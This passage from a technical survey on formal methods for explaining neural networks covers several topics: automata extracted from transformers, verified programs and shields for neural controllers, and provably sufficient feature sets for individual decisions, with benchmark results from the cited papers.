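Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not update a state vector from symbol to symbol. Each output can depend directly on all earlier symbols. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) handles this by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracting an automaton from the recurrent network. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton then reflects the recurrent network's states. They apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the transformer itself, using the activations just before its output layer as the state vector.

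They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of seven languages, they recovered the intended automaton from all three transformers, usually in about 0.2 seconds. The more important of the two exceptions was parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s is odd. The parity transformers made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average, but the method still returned the correct parity automaton for two of the three, in under a quarter of a second. Near the end of the long strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time, no better than guessing. The method had compared them only on strings too short to show the difference, so it returned the automaton the transformers were supposed to learn instead of one that matched their behavior.

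The method was more revealing for transformers trained only on accepted strings. For the language "only 1s", the extracted automaton matched the transformer perfectly but lacked the rejecting state that a 0 should lead to. Such a transformer can still get a perfect score on a common measure that ignores everything after the first invalid symbol.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, need no activations at all. They use a random test for equivalence questions, so the transformer can be a black box. They also learn grammars with nesting, which can describe balanced brackets at any depth. An earlier version of the method, for recurrent networks, never asked the network about strings with unmatched brackets and simply recorded them as rejected. With this shortcut, da Silva and Yovine extracted a tidy two-rule grammar for balanced brackets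 from a transformer trained on that language.

They then let the learner query the transformer on unmatched strings too. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unmatched strings queried, and the tree automaton behind the grammar grew from 2 states to 53. The learner chose these strings, so the figures don't give an error rate for unmatched strings in general. But the two-rule grammar explained the transformer well only on balanced strings, where the transformer had little opportunity to be wrong.

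### When there is no small automaton

The main objection to this approach is that many networks have no small automaton to find. No finite automaton recognises balanced brackets at every depth, so L* would never finish on a network that had really learned them. Even training on a small automaton doesn't guarantee that the network will behave like one. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned two languages with small automata perfectly but never got above 98.3% on a third. Results for large automata are worse. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a study in which transformers trained on board games and city maps did not reconstruct the underlying automaton. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) did extract simple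 programs from transformers that generalise to longer strings than they were trained on, but it leaves open whether language models contain anything similar.

A failed extraction can still be useful. The 134-state automaton for the e-mail network explained almost nothing, but the search for it found three invalid addresses that the network accepts. The size of an unfinished automaton is also informative, because L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one. Any exact automaton for the digit network therefore needs at least 118 states, while one for the intended language needs seven.

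I find this reply convincing for debugging, where somebody knows the right answer. For example, anyone can see that "25.net" is not an e-mail address. But if a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a counterexample shows only that the automaton and the network disagree, and a person still has to decide whether the network made a mistake.

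## Programs that stand in for a neural controller, from 2018

A neural controller, also called a policy, works in a loop. It reads the state of a system, such as a car's speed and position, and chooses an action, which helps determine the next state it reads. A mistake can therefore affect later decisions, unlike in the previous section, where the networks classify each string separately. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up over a long run.

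This makes a controller harder to imitate. Suppose a network drives down the middle of a lane, and someone fits a program to its recorded steering. If the program steers slightly too far left, it soon reaches the edge of the lane. The network never went there, so no example shows how to get back. The program may have a fidelity of 99% on the recorded states, but it ends up in other states when it drives. Even if it disagreed with the network on only 1% of those, independently at each step, about 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one disagreement.

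The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the program control the system, records the states the program reaches, and runs the network on those states to see which actions it would have taken. It then adds these state-action pairs to the examples and fits the program again. When the program is a decision tree, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), DAgger collects states from both the network's runs and the tree's. The new states resemble counterexamples because they come from the current program's mistakes. But DAgger has no checker, so it never proves that the program and the network agree.

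### A racing program guided by a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to write programs for a car-racing simulator. They first trained a network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. They then wrote a grammar for the programs. Each program uses if-statements to choose between PID controllers, a standard design that reacts to the gap between a reading and its target, to the sum of recent gaps, and to the latest change in the reading. One program for acceleration amounts to this:

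```
if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                              target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 · (target − RPM)
             + 0.01 · (sum of the last five gaps between target and RPM)
             + 48.79 · (previous RPM − RPM)
```

It reads only the engine speed (RPM) and the car's position on the track, although 29 sensors were available.

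The search starts from a program that imitates the network on a recorded lap. In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the network's actions on the readings from that lap join the examples. The search then tries programs of similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one closest to the network on all examples. It stops when the reward no longer improves. Verma and colleagues also switched off parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

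| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without states from its own laps | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without the restricted grammar | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |

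The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but its steering varied only about a quarter as much. It also finished all four tracks that were new to both, while the network crashed on each. When the two sensors the program depends on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

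Each of these advantages is a difference between the program's behaviour and the network's. Someone who read the program to understand the network would not learn that the network steers jerkily or crashes on new tracks. Verma and colleagues used the network to guide the search towards a program with high reward, and did not aim for an exact match.

They also proved a few properties of the finished programs. For the program above, they proved that if the last six RPM readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. These proofs came after the search, so a failed proof would not have led to a better program.

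### Proving a program safe, region by region

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) makes the safety proof part of the synthesis loop. The user supplies equations for how the system moves, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The learner looks for a program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables, that acts like the network and never leads to an unsafe state.

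To fit the program's weights, the learner shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both versions, and moves the weights towards the version whose actions were closer to the network's. It compares actions in states from the program's own runs and gives a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.

No number of runs can show that the program is safe forever, so Zhu and colleagues look for an invariant, which is a region that the system never leaves and that contains every starting state but no unsafe state. They describe the region with a function E that is at most 0 on the starting states and above 0 on the unsafe ones, and that never increases from one step to the next.

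For example, a system might have a single number x as its state, with next value x + 0.1·(x + a), where a is the controller's action. x starts between −1 and 1 and must never reach 2 or −2. If the program is a = −2x, the next value is 0.9x. The function E = x² − 1 meets all three conditions, because each step shrinks x². For real systems, Zhu and colleagues use polynomials, usually of degree four, and find the coefficients with a numerical optimiser.

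One program may not be enough for all starting states. The full loop is:

```
1  pick a starting state that no proof covers yet
2  take all starting states as the region to work on
3  fit a program to the network on runs that start in the region
4  look for an invariant for this program
5  if there is none: halve the region around the chosen state; go to line 3
6  keep the program and its invariant; mark the invariant's states as covered
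7  if a solver finds an uncovered starting state: go to line 1; otherwise stop
```

The result is a program of the form "if the state is in the first invariant, use the first rule; otherwise, if it is in the second, use the second", and so on. For one oscillator with state variables x and y, the first rule was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the loop fitted a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y. Together, the two invariants covered every starting state.

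Zhu and colleagues call the uncovered state a counterexample, but it is weaker than the counterexamples in earlier sections because the first rule may be safe there. The optimiser may only have failed to find a polynomial that proves it. The loop may also run forever, because the region in line 5 can keep shrinking.

It did end on all 15 of their benchmarks, after between 41 seconds and 20 minutes. Eleven programs needed a single rule, and the others had two to four branches. Here are seven of them:

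| System | State variables | Branches | Time to find program (s) | Network's failures in 1,000 runs | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 68 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0 | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 | 60 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 4 | 998 | 47 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 185 | 61 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
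| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 | 40 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 | 371 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The program took longer to settle than the network on every benchmark, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using the program as a shield. The network still chooses the actions, and the shield predicts the state each one would lead to. If that state lies outside the invariant, the program's action replaces the network's. This prevented every failure in the simulations and added 2% to 21% to the running time. The shield intervened 65 times in five million decisions on the pendulum and 93,703 times on the oscillator with a filter.

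### A safe stand-in or a faithful explanation

The proof shows that the program is safe. It does not show that the program agrees with the network, and Zhu and colleagues say that it does not carry over to the network. None of the three conditions on E involves the network. In the one-number example, the same E also proves that a = −20x is safe, although its output is ten times as large, so at most one of the two programs can match a given network.

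The results show that many of the programs do not match their networks. On eight of the benchmarks, the network reached an unsafe state in simulation. The program provably never does, so it must choose a different action somewhere along each of those runs. On the other seven, the shield never intervened, which shows only that the network stayed inside the invariant. On one of these, data-centre cooling, the program took almost three times as many steps to settle as the network.

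The branches are misleading too. A split marks the edge of what one proof covers, whereas in a decision tree fitted to a network, it suggests that the network behaves differently on the two sides. The first two rules for the pendulum are nearly the same, −17.28η − 10.09ω and −17.34η − 10.74ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The condition that separates them is a polynomial with 13 terms, which few people could picture. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's safety limit from 90 to 30 degrees, the loop produced a new program for the same network.

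A reader learns from such a rule that the controller pushes against the lean and the swing, but any controller that keeps a pendulum upright has to do roughly that.

One extra check would turn the stand-in into an approximate explanation. A network verifier could search the invariant for a state where the program's action and the network's differ by more than some tolerance. If it proved that no such state exists, the user would have a readable rule with a guaranteed margin of error. In the one-number example, if the actions never differ by more than 1, the next value of x is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in size, so the network can never leave the safe region either.

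In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, a later paper on shields, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) start from a rule computed by a standard control-design method, without using the network. Their checker computes which starting states are safe under the rule, and the remaining states serve as counterexamples for adjusting it. They deliberately dropped the earlier requirement that the rule resemble the network, because an unsafe network is a poor model for a safe rule. The shield intervenes whenever the network's action differs from the rule's by more than a threshold.

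On eight systems, both these shields and those of Zhu and colleagues prevented every failure in simulation, but these had 2.2 times less time overhead and made on average 1.5 times fewer interventions. The comparison shows that a good shield does not need to resemble the network it protects. The proof covers only the rule, on a linear approximation of the system. Shi and colleagues tuned the threshold by simulation, so the safety of the network and shield together was tested but not proved.

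### Small networks as proofs

The loop can also produce the proof itself. In Edwards, Peruffo and Abate's *Fossil 2.0* (2023), the candidate is a small network that serves as E. To prove stability instead of safety, the tool searches for a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and which decreases along every path. In the one-number example, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.81. The learner trains the candidate on sample states, and an SMT solver checks the conditions over the whole region.

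Here the counterexamples point to actual faults in the candidate, which gives a better idea of how well the loop handles moving systems. Edwards and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks ten times each. Twelve succeeded every time and four succeeded nine times. These 16 had two or three state variables and took under 43 seconds on average. The only larger system, with eight variables, succeeded seven times and took about two minutes, three quarters of it in the solver. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so the tool stops after a fixed number of rounds.

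Zhu and colleagues handled up to 18 variables, but they used a numerical optimiser. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes such techniques as numerically sensitive and generally unsound, so it uses SMT solvers instead. Fossil can also train a controller along with its proof. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do the same, producing a safety certificate and a controller that work together.

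### Verified policies in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, it is still difficult to extend a proof about a program to the network it stands in for. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to networks that steer a team of five drones on a grid. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%. Using a probabilistic model checker, which computes how likely an event is in a model, they calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision for the trees.

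The guaranteed upper limit on the networks' collision rate is 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%, because in the worst case each of the 200 steps adds the full 2.1% of disagreement. A limit above 100% is uninformative, so Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. The trees and networks differed more in how often they captured all three targets, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occurred: 68% were in crowded states and only 7% were close to a collision.

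Each tree has about 1,800 decision nodes, so it is better suited to model checking than to human reading. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites the argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone decisions.

Other work avoids the transfer problem by verifying the policy that will run. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network directly, and a model checker checks whether the policy meets the requirement. In one run, extra training on optimal actions raised the policy's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the violation. The final policy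 is verified, but it is still a network that people cannot interpret.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable Python controllers for a steel-rolling simulator, so there was no network to explain. The Z3 solver proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers, including that none rolls the steel too thin. An early version of the audit tool had also produced invalid proofs of a fourth property for 63 of them, because it kept outdated values for code it could not translate.

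The best controller met all three safety properties but still got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The largest cut allowed was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick to finish in one step. The controller instead output a 0.5 mm cut, which the simulator ignores because it is under 1 mm, and kept doing so until the run ended. Siboni and colleagues note that one more line in the specification, requiring a cut of at least 1 mm whenever one is possible, would have exposed the fault.

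## The features that settle a single decision, from 2019

The rules, automata and programs in the earlier sections describe a network on a whole domain, and an exact description of that kind is often too long to read. If a network rejects someone's loan application, that person only needs to know which facts in the application were enough to settle the decision, whatever the other facts were. Such a group of facts was called a sufficient feature set in the first section.

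Let x be the input to explain and S a set of its features. S is sufficient for the decision N(x) if

∀ z ∈ D :  (z agrees with x on every feature in S)  →  N(z) = N(x)

We test whether S is sufficient by keeping the features in S at their values in x, letting the others vary, and having a solver look for a z with N(z) ≠ N(x). Such a z is a refuting input, and an answer of *unsat* proves that S is sufficient. The query covers a box of inputs, so the network verifiers described earlier can answer it without modification.

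The set of all features is always sufficient and explains nothing, so the aim is to find a small one.

### Dropping one feature at a time

The simplest method starts with every feature in S, then takes them out one at a time and runs the query after each removal. The feature stays out if the solver returns *unsat* and goes back in if the solver finds a refuting input. This requires one query per feature, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

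No feature can be removed from the final set S if it is still to settle the decision. Suppose a feature was restored because an input z refuted the set without it. Later steps only shrink S, so z still agrees with x on every other feature in S and still refutes the set without that feature.

A smaller set may still exist. The ten-input network from the first section computes "x1 and (x2 or x3)", so it outputs 0 on the all-zero input, and x1 = 0 alone settles that decision. But if the method tries to drop x1 first, it succeeds, because x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 together also force the output to 0. It then has to keep both x2 and x3, so it returns two features instead of one.

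The method is useful even for models that people can read. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that explanations read directly off decision trees can be arbitrarily redundant. A path through a tree may check many features that the decision doesn't depend on.

### A loop for the smallest set

The method above uses each refuting input once and then discards it, but the same input can rule out other candidate sets. Suppose z differs from x only on features x2, x3 and x7 and gets a different label. Every sufficient set must then contain at least one of these three features. A set with none of them would contain only features on which z and x agree, so z would refute it.

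So each refuting input adds a demand, and the learner can look for the smallest set that meets all the demands so far:

```
1  demands := empty list
2  S := a smallest set with at least one feature from every demand
3  ask the solver for a z in D that agrees with x on S and has N(z) ≠ N(x)
4  if there is none: stop; return S
5  add the list of features on which z differs from x to the demands; go to line 2
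```

The first unrefuted set, S, is a smallest sufficient set. The solver has shown that S is sufficient. Any other sufficient set meets every demand, as we have just seen, and S is a smallest set that does, so no sufficient set is smaller than S. The loop must also end, because whenever a set is refuted, the new demand contains none of its features, so the learner never proposes that set again.

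For the input 1110000000, where the ten-input network outputs 1, the loop can run like this:

| Query | Candidate S | Refuting input | Features that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0110000000 | x1 |
| 2 | x1 | 1000000000 | x2, x3 |
| 3 | x1, x2 | none exists | |

In the third round, the learner could instead have chosen {x1, x3}, which is also sufficient. Three queries were enough, while dropping features one at a time would have taken ten.

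The loop is this quick only if the refuting inputs change few features. If the solver had first returned 0001111111, which differs from x everywhere, the demand would have been only that the set can't be empty. To fix this, we change the features of 0001111111 back to their values in x one by one, running the network after each change and undoing the change if the original label returns. That leaves 1000000000 and the much stronger demand "x2 or x3", and it takes ten runs of the network and no solver queries.

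The features in a demand form a contrastive set, meaning that changing them is enough to change the label. In Marques-Silva's terms, a sufficient set is an answer to "why?" and a contrastive set is an answer to "why not?". The two kinds of set determine each other. A set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set. If it were not sufficient, a refuting input would reveal a contrastive set that it misses. For 1110000000, the contrastive sets from which no feature can be removed are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Taking one feature from each gives {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the two smallest sufficient sets. A rejected applicant may well prefer a contrastive set, because it lists what would have to change.

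### First results on neural networks

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied both methods to neural networks. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019, adapts the loop from an existing method in logic and relies on that method's proof of correctness. Ignatiev and colleagues used 12 small data sets with 9 to 32 features. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and an accuracy of at least 92%. They allowed 30 minutes per data set to explain every record in it. An optimiser that treats each unit's on/off state as a whole-number variable was usually faster than the best SMT solver they tried. These are its averages per record on half of the data sets:

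| Data set | Features | Size, dropping one at a time | Time (s) | Size, smallest set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Heart scans | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 | 6.44 | 0.67 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| Types of glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 | 7.68 | 0.29 |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | |

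The loop for the smallest set ran out of time on three data sets. On the other nine, the smallest sets contained 53% of the features on average, compared with 58% for dropping features one at a time. On the hepatitis data, the smallest sets took almost 50 times as long to find. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of the smallest sets questionable, which seems fair given these figures. For some records, neither method could remove many features, and at least one hepatitis patient's smallest set contained all 19.

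They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. Dropping pixels one at a time took 53 seconds per image on average and left about 500 of the 784 pixels, or 64%. The loop did not find a smallest set within an hour.

The order in which the method dropped pixels strongly affected the result. When it worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that this explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint why the image got its label. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave sets of pixels they considered better. Someone who sees only one set can't tell how much of its shape comes from the network and how much from the order.

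A sufficient set is also specific to one network. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the same voting records and explained each network's classification of the same Republican's record. The sets contained between three and five of the 16 votes. Earlier work on a different kind of classifier, a Bayesian network, had found that the smallest set for this record had nine.

### Refuting inputs that could not occur

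When a set of features leaves 284 pixels free, a counterexample may fill them with speckles that no pen would produce. In a loan application, it may describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The solver can return these inputs because the query doesn't rule them out. Each one adds a constraint, so the sets grow to cover cases that never arise.

One reply is to add background constraints to the query. Suppose x2 in the ten-input network means "has a job", x3 means "has a pension", and the bank only considers applicants with at least one of these. The refuting input 1000000000 then lies outside the domain, and x1 alone is sufficient for 1110000000. Marques-Silva lists such constraints among the field's recent topics, since not every combination of feature values may be possible. They suit tables of data, where somebody can write the rules down, better than images, where it is much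 harder to write a formula for "looks like a handwritten digit".

Most work on images since then has instead limited the neighbourhood, letting the features outside S move by at most a small amount ε from their values in x. This keeps every refuting input close to the real image. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for photographs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the usual 255 grey levels.

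If no change of up to ε alters the network's label, the empty set is sufficient, whatever the image is. A set of 200 pixels shows that some change within ε would alter the label and that fixing those pixels prevents this, but not that they make the image a 4.

### Faster proofs for larger networks

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. They merge units that behave alike and replace their outputs with ranges. The smaller network then returns a range for each label's score that always contains the original score, so a set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

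The converse fails, because the ranges may overlap even when the true scores don't. So if the query fails on the smaller network, they run the original network on the refuting input. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise the refuting input is spurious, and they split some of the merged units and try again. This is the CEGAR loop of the 2000s, with groups of units in place of groups of states. They start with 10% of the units and add another 10% at each refinement.

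The method returns the same set as the standard method, which drops features on the full network, if both run to completion. On 100 images from each dataset, it cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 units, much larger than the networks of 2018. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the method reduced the set to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard method.

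Anchors and SIS rely on sampling instead of proofs, so they can't guarantee that the sets of features they find are sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. SIS did slightly worse on all three.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) present FaVeX in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The algorithm saves time by reusing work between queries, since each differs only slightly from the last. It tries to free many pixels at once, halves the batch when that fails, and returns to single pixels if batches stop helping. To find a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest in the previous search and changes only the newly freed pixels. On a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, freeing pixels one at a time took 688 seconds per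 image, batches alone took 477, and FaVeX took 30.

All three runs left about 287 of the 1,024 pixels because they dropped pixels in the same order. With the order from VeriX, an earlier tool that also drops pixels one at a time, the average number left rose to 852. The order can therefore matter far more than one would expect from the gap between the two methods in the 2018 experiments.

On larger networks, many queries time out. The usual method then keeps the pixel in the set, which is safe but fills the set with pixels that nobody has shown to matter. De Palma and colleagues tested this on a digit network with 230,000 ReLU units, trained to be easier to verify. The usual method took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels. It found no refuting inputs, so all 452 were kept because of timeouts.

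Their alternative is to mark such a pixel "unknown" and let it vary in later queries. This enlarges the region, which makes refuting inputs easier to find. Averaged over only three images, the time fell to 74 minutes and the result had 457 pixels, of which 207 came with a refuting input and 249 were unknown. A reader can at least start with the 207, though a refuting input doesn't prove that its pixel belongs in the set. In the paper's own nine-feature example, the usual method proves that feature 8 can be left out. The new method lists feature 8 among those with a refuting input, because the input it finds also changes feature 7, which is unknown.

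### Asking about one rival class

The query that looks for a counterexample accepts any other label, so the answer often concerns the nearest class. For a stop sign, that may be "no passing", when the dangerous mistake would be to read it as "60 km/h". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the other class.

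The tool ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the rival label's score. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of this ranking that can all change by up to ε while the original label's score stays above the rival's. It uses binary search, so an image of 784 pixels needs about ten queries.

| | Digits, VeriX | Digits, ViTaX | Traffic signs, VeriX | Traffic signs, ViTaX |
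|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 700 | 12 | 1,536 | 47 |
| Pixels in the set | 472 | 121 | 765 | 31 |
| "Fidelity" | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

Only the running times of VeriX and ViTaX are easy to compare. VeriX returns pixels that have to stay fixed, whereas ViTaX returns pixels that may change. A small ViTaX set is therefore a bad sign, because the guarantee no longer holds once a few more pixels change. The ViTaX paper also measures fidelity differently from other work in this field. Its measure is how far changing the chosen pixels pushes the network towards the rival class, which is the same criterion ViTaX uses to choose them. The guarantee covers only the named rival, so the network could still switch to a third class.

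The same idea would work for sufficient sets. If the solver looks for a z with the label "60 km/h" instead of any label other than "stop", fewer inputs can refute a candidate, so the smallest sufficient set shrinks or stays the same size.

### From single values to regions

A sufficient set covers only inputs that repeat the exact values of x. If the features are continuous, hardly any other input does. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

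```
h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)
class 1 if h1 ≥ 4·h2, otherwise class 2
```

The input (1, 1, 3) gives h1 = 5 and h2 = 0, so it belongs to class 1. Several kinds of explanation are correct for this decision, and they cover very different shares of the domain:

| Explanation | Condition for class 1 | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient feature set | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0% (a line) |
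| Intervals | 1 ≤ x1 and 3 ≤ x3 | 19% |
| Region | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |
| Everything in class 1 | 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2 | 91% |

The third condition is easy to check. Since x2 is at most 4, it cannot exceed x1 + x3, so h2 is 0 and the network must choose class 1. The last line follows from the weights and describes the network completely, so in this example the explanation of one decision can be extended to explain the whole network.

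To find such regions, Kolárik and colleagues use the proof behind an *unsat* reply, whereas the loops in the earlier sections use the inputs a solver finds. Let A be the statement that the input equals x, and let B be the statement that the network gives the input a different class from x. A and B contradict each other. From the proof of this, some solvers can compute a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables that A and B share, here the inputs. The interpolant is therefore true of x, and every input that satisfies it gets the same class as x. It typically consists of limits on weighted sums of features, such as x1 + x3 ≥ 4.

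These formulas can be harder to read than a list of features, especially when each sum has 20 features. Kolárik and colleagues' tool, SpEXplAIn, lets the user choose how strong or how compact the formula should be, and restrict the widening to certain features.

### Networks built as sums

Each solver query is NP-hard, and finding a smallest sufficient set can take exponentially many of them in the worst case. The design of a neural additive model avoids this. The model has a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs, and the sign of the total decides the class.

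Suppose the total for x is 5, so the class changes only if the total falls below 0. For each feature, a verifier computes how much the total could drop if that feature alone varied. The features don't interact, so these drops add up. If they are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, the first three features can vary freely without changing the class, because their drops sum to only 4. If any four varied, the total could drop by at least 8, which is enough to change the class. The other two features therefore form a smallest sufficient set. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

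An additive model whose parts each read one feature can't represent a rule like "x1 and x2, or neither". Refaeli and colleagues studied additive models whose parts read several features at once. They proved that the exponential worst case returns even if each part reads at most a fixed number of features, because two parts may share a free feature, and a value that counts against the decision in one part may support it in the other.

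They offer two ways around this. The first gives each part its own copy of a shared feature, so the copies can take different values. This is safe but may reject a good set. In their example, freeing x2 leaves the total at 1 whether x2 is 0 or 1. With separate copies, one part uses x2 = 0, the other uses x2 = 1, and the total falls to −4. The second way is to train models whose parts overlap so little that they form small separate groups. Drops then add up across groups, and the result is a true smallest set.

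Refaeli and colleagues tested the second method on nine data sets, with free features limited to changes of 0.1. They compared it with dropping features in a fixed order and in order of sensitivity:

| Data set | Size, smallest set | Size, fixed order | Size, by sensitivity | Times in the same order (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31% | 66% | 55% | 216 / 3,064 / 1,620 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21% | 55% | 62% | 710 / 2,991 / 3,216 |
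| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20% | 32% | 24% | 40 / 1,334 / 168 |
| Adult (income) | 20% | 26% | 24% | 867 / 1,070 / 1,090 |
| California house prices | 16% | 17% | 16% | 50 / 10 / 10 |

It gave the smallest sets on all nine and was the fastest on seven. The method with private copies was the fastest on eight but gave the smallest sets on only four.

On the two credit data sets, dropping features left about twice as many as necessary, or more, a much larger gap than Ignatiev and colleagues found. Unfinished queries may explain some of the gap, since those runs averaged up to 54 minutes. The results are still encouraging for anyone who can choose the model before training it. On HELOC, a bank could explain a decision with a fifth of the features and prove that no smaller set would do, though only within the small neighbourhood.

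### Sets that are right most of the time

For ordinary networks, the guaranteed sets are often still too large to be informative. A list of 457 pixels, for example, explains little. Researchers commonly relax the guarantee by calling a set sufficient at level δ if the network's label stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values.

If each free feature of the ten-input network is equally likely to be 0 or 1, x1 alone is sufficient for 1110000000 at a level of 75%. This reduces the set from two features to one, but the prediction is wrong on one input in four. The 75% figure also depends on the distribution, and would be much lower if x2 and x3 were usually 0.

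A less obvious drawback is that the methods above stop working. The threshold allows some counterexamples, so finding one is no longer enough to refute an explanation, and the checker has to estimate how common they are. Dropping features one at a time also loses its guarantee, because fixing one more feature can lower the probability of the same output. For the input 1000000000, the network outputs 0. With no features fixed, it outputs 0 on 62.5% of inputs, but with x1 fixed at 1, it does so on only 25%.

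Suppose δ is 60% and we try to drop x2, x3 and x1 in that order. Without x2, the level is 50%, so x2 stays, and the same happens with x3. Without x1, the level is 100%, so x1 is dropped. The method also drops x4 to x10 and returns {x2, x3}, although the empty set reaches 62.5%. A second pass would reveal this, but in other cases even repeated passes stop at a set that is larger than necessary.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) describe how hard these problems are. For a decision tree, it is easy to find an exactly sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. Earlier work had shown that the task is NP-hard, even for a tree, when the set only has to be sufficient with at least a given probability. For neural networks, this probabilistic version is NP-hard even if the values of the free features are drawn from a fixed list of recorded inputs.

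In their new results, they look for one set of features that settles the network's decisions with probability δ on average, instead of a set for a single decision. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time works again. With a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. If the features are also independent, adding the most useful feature at each step finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single decision, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP, even when the data set holds one input.

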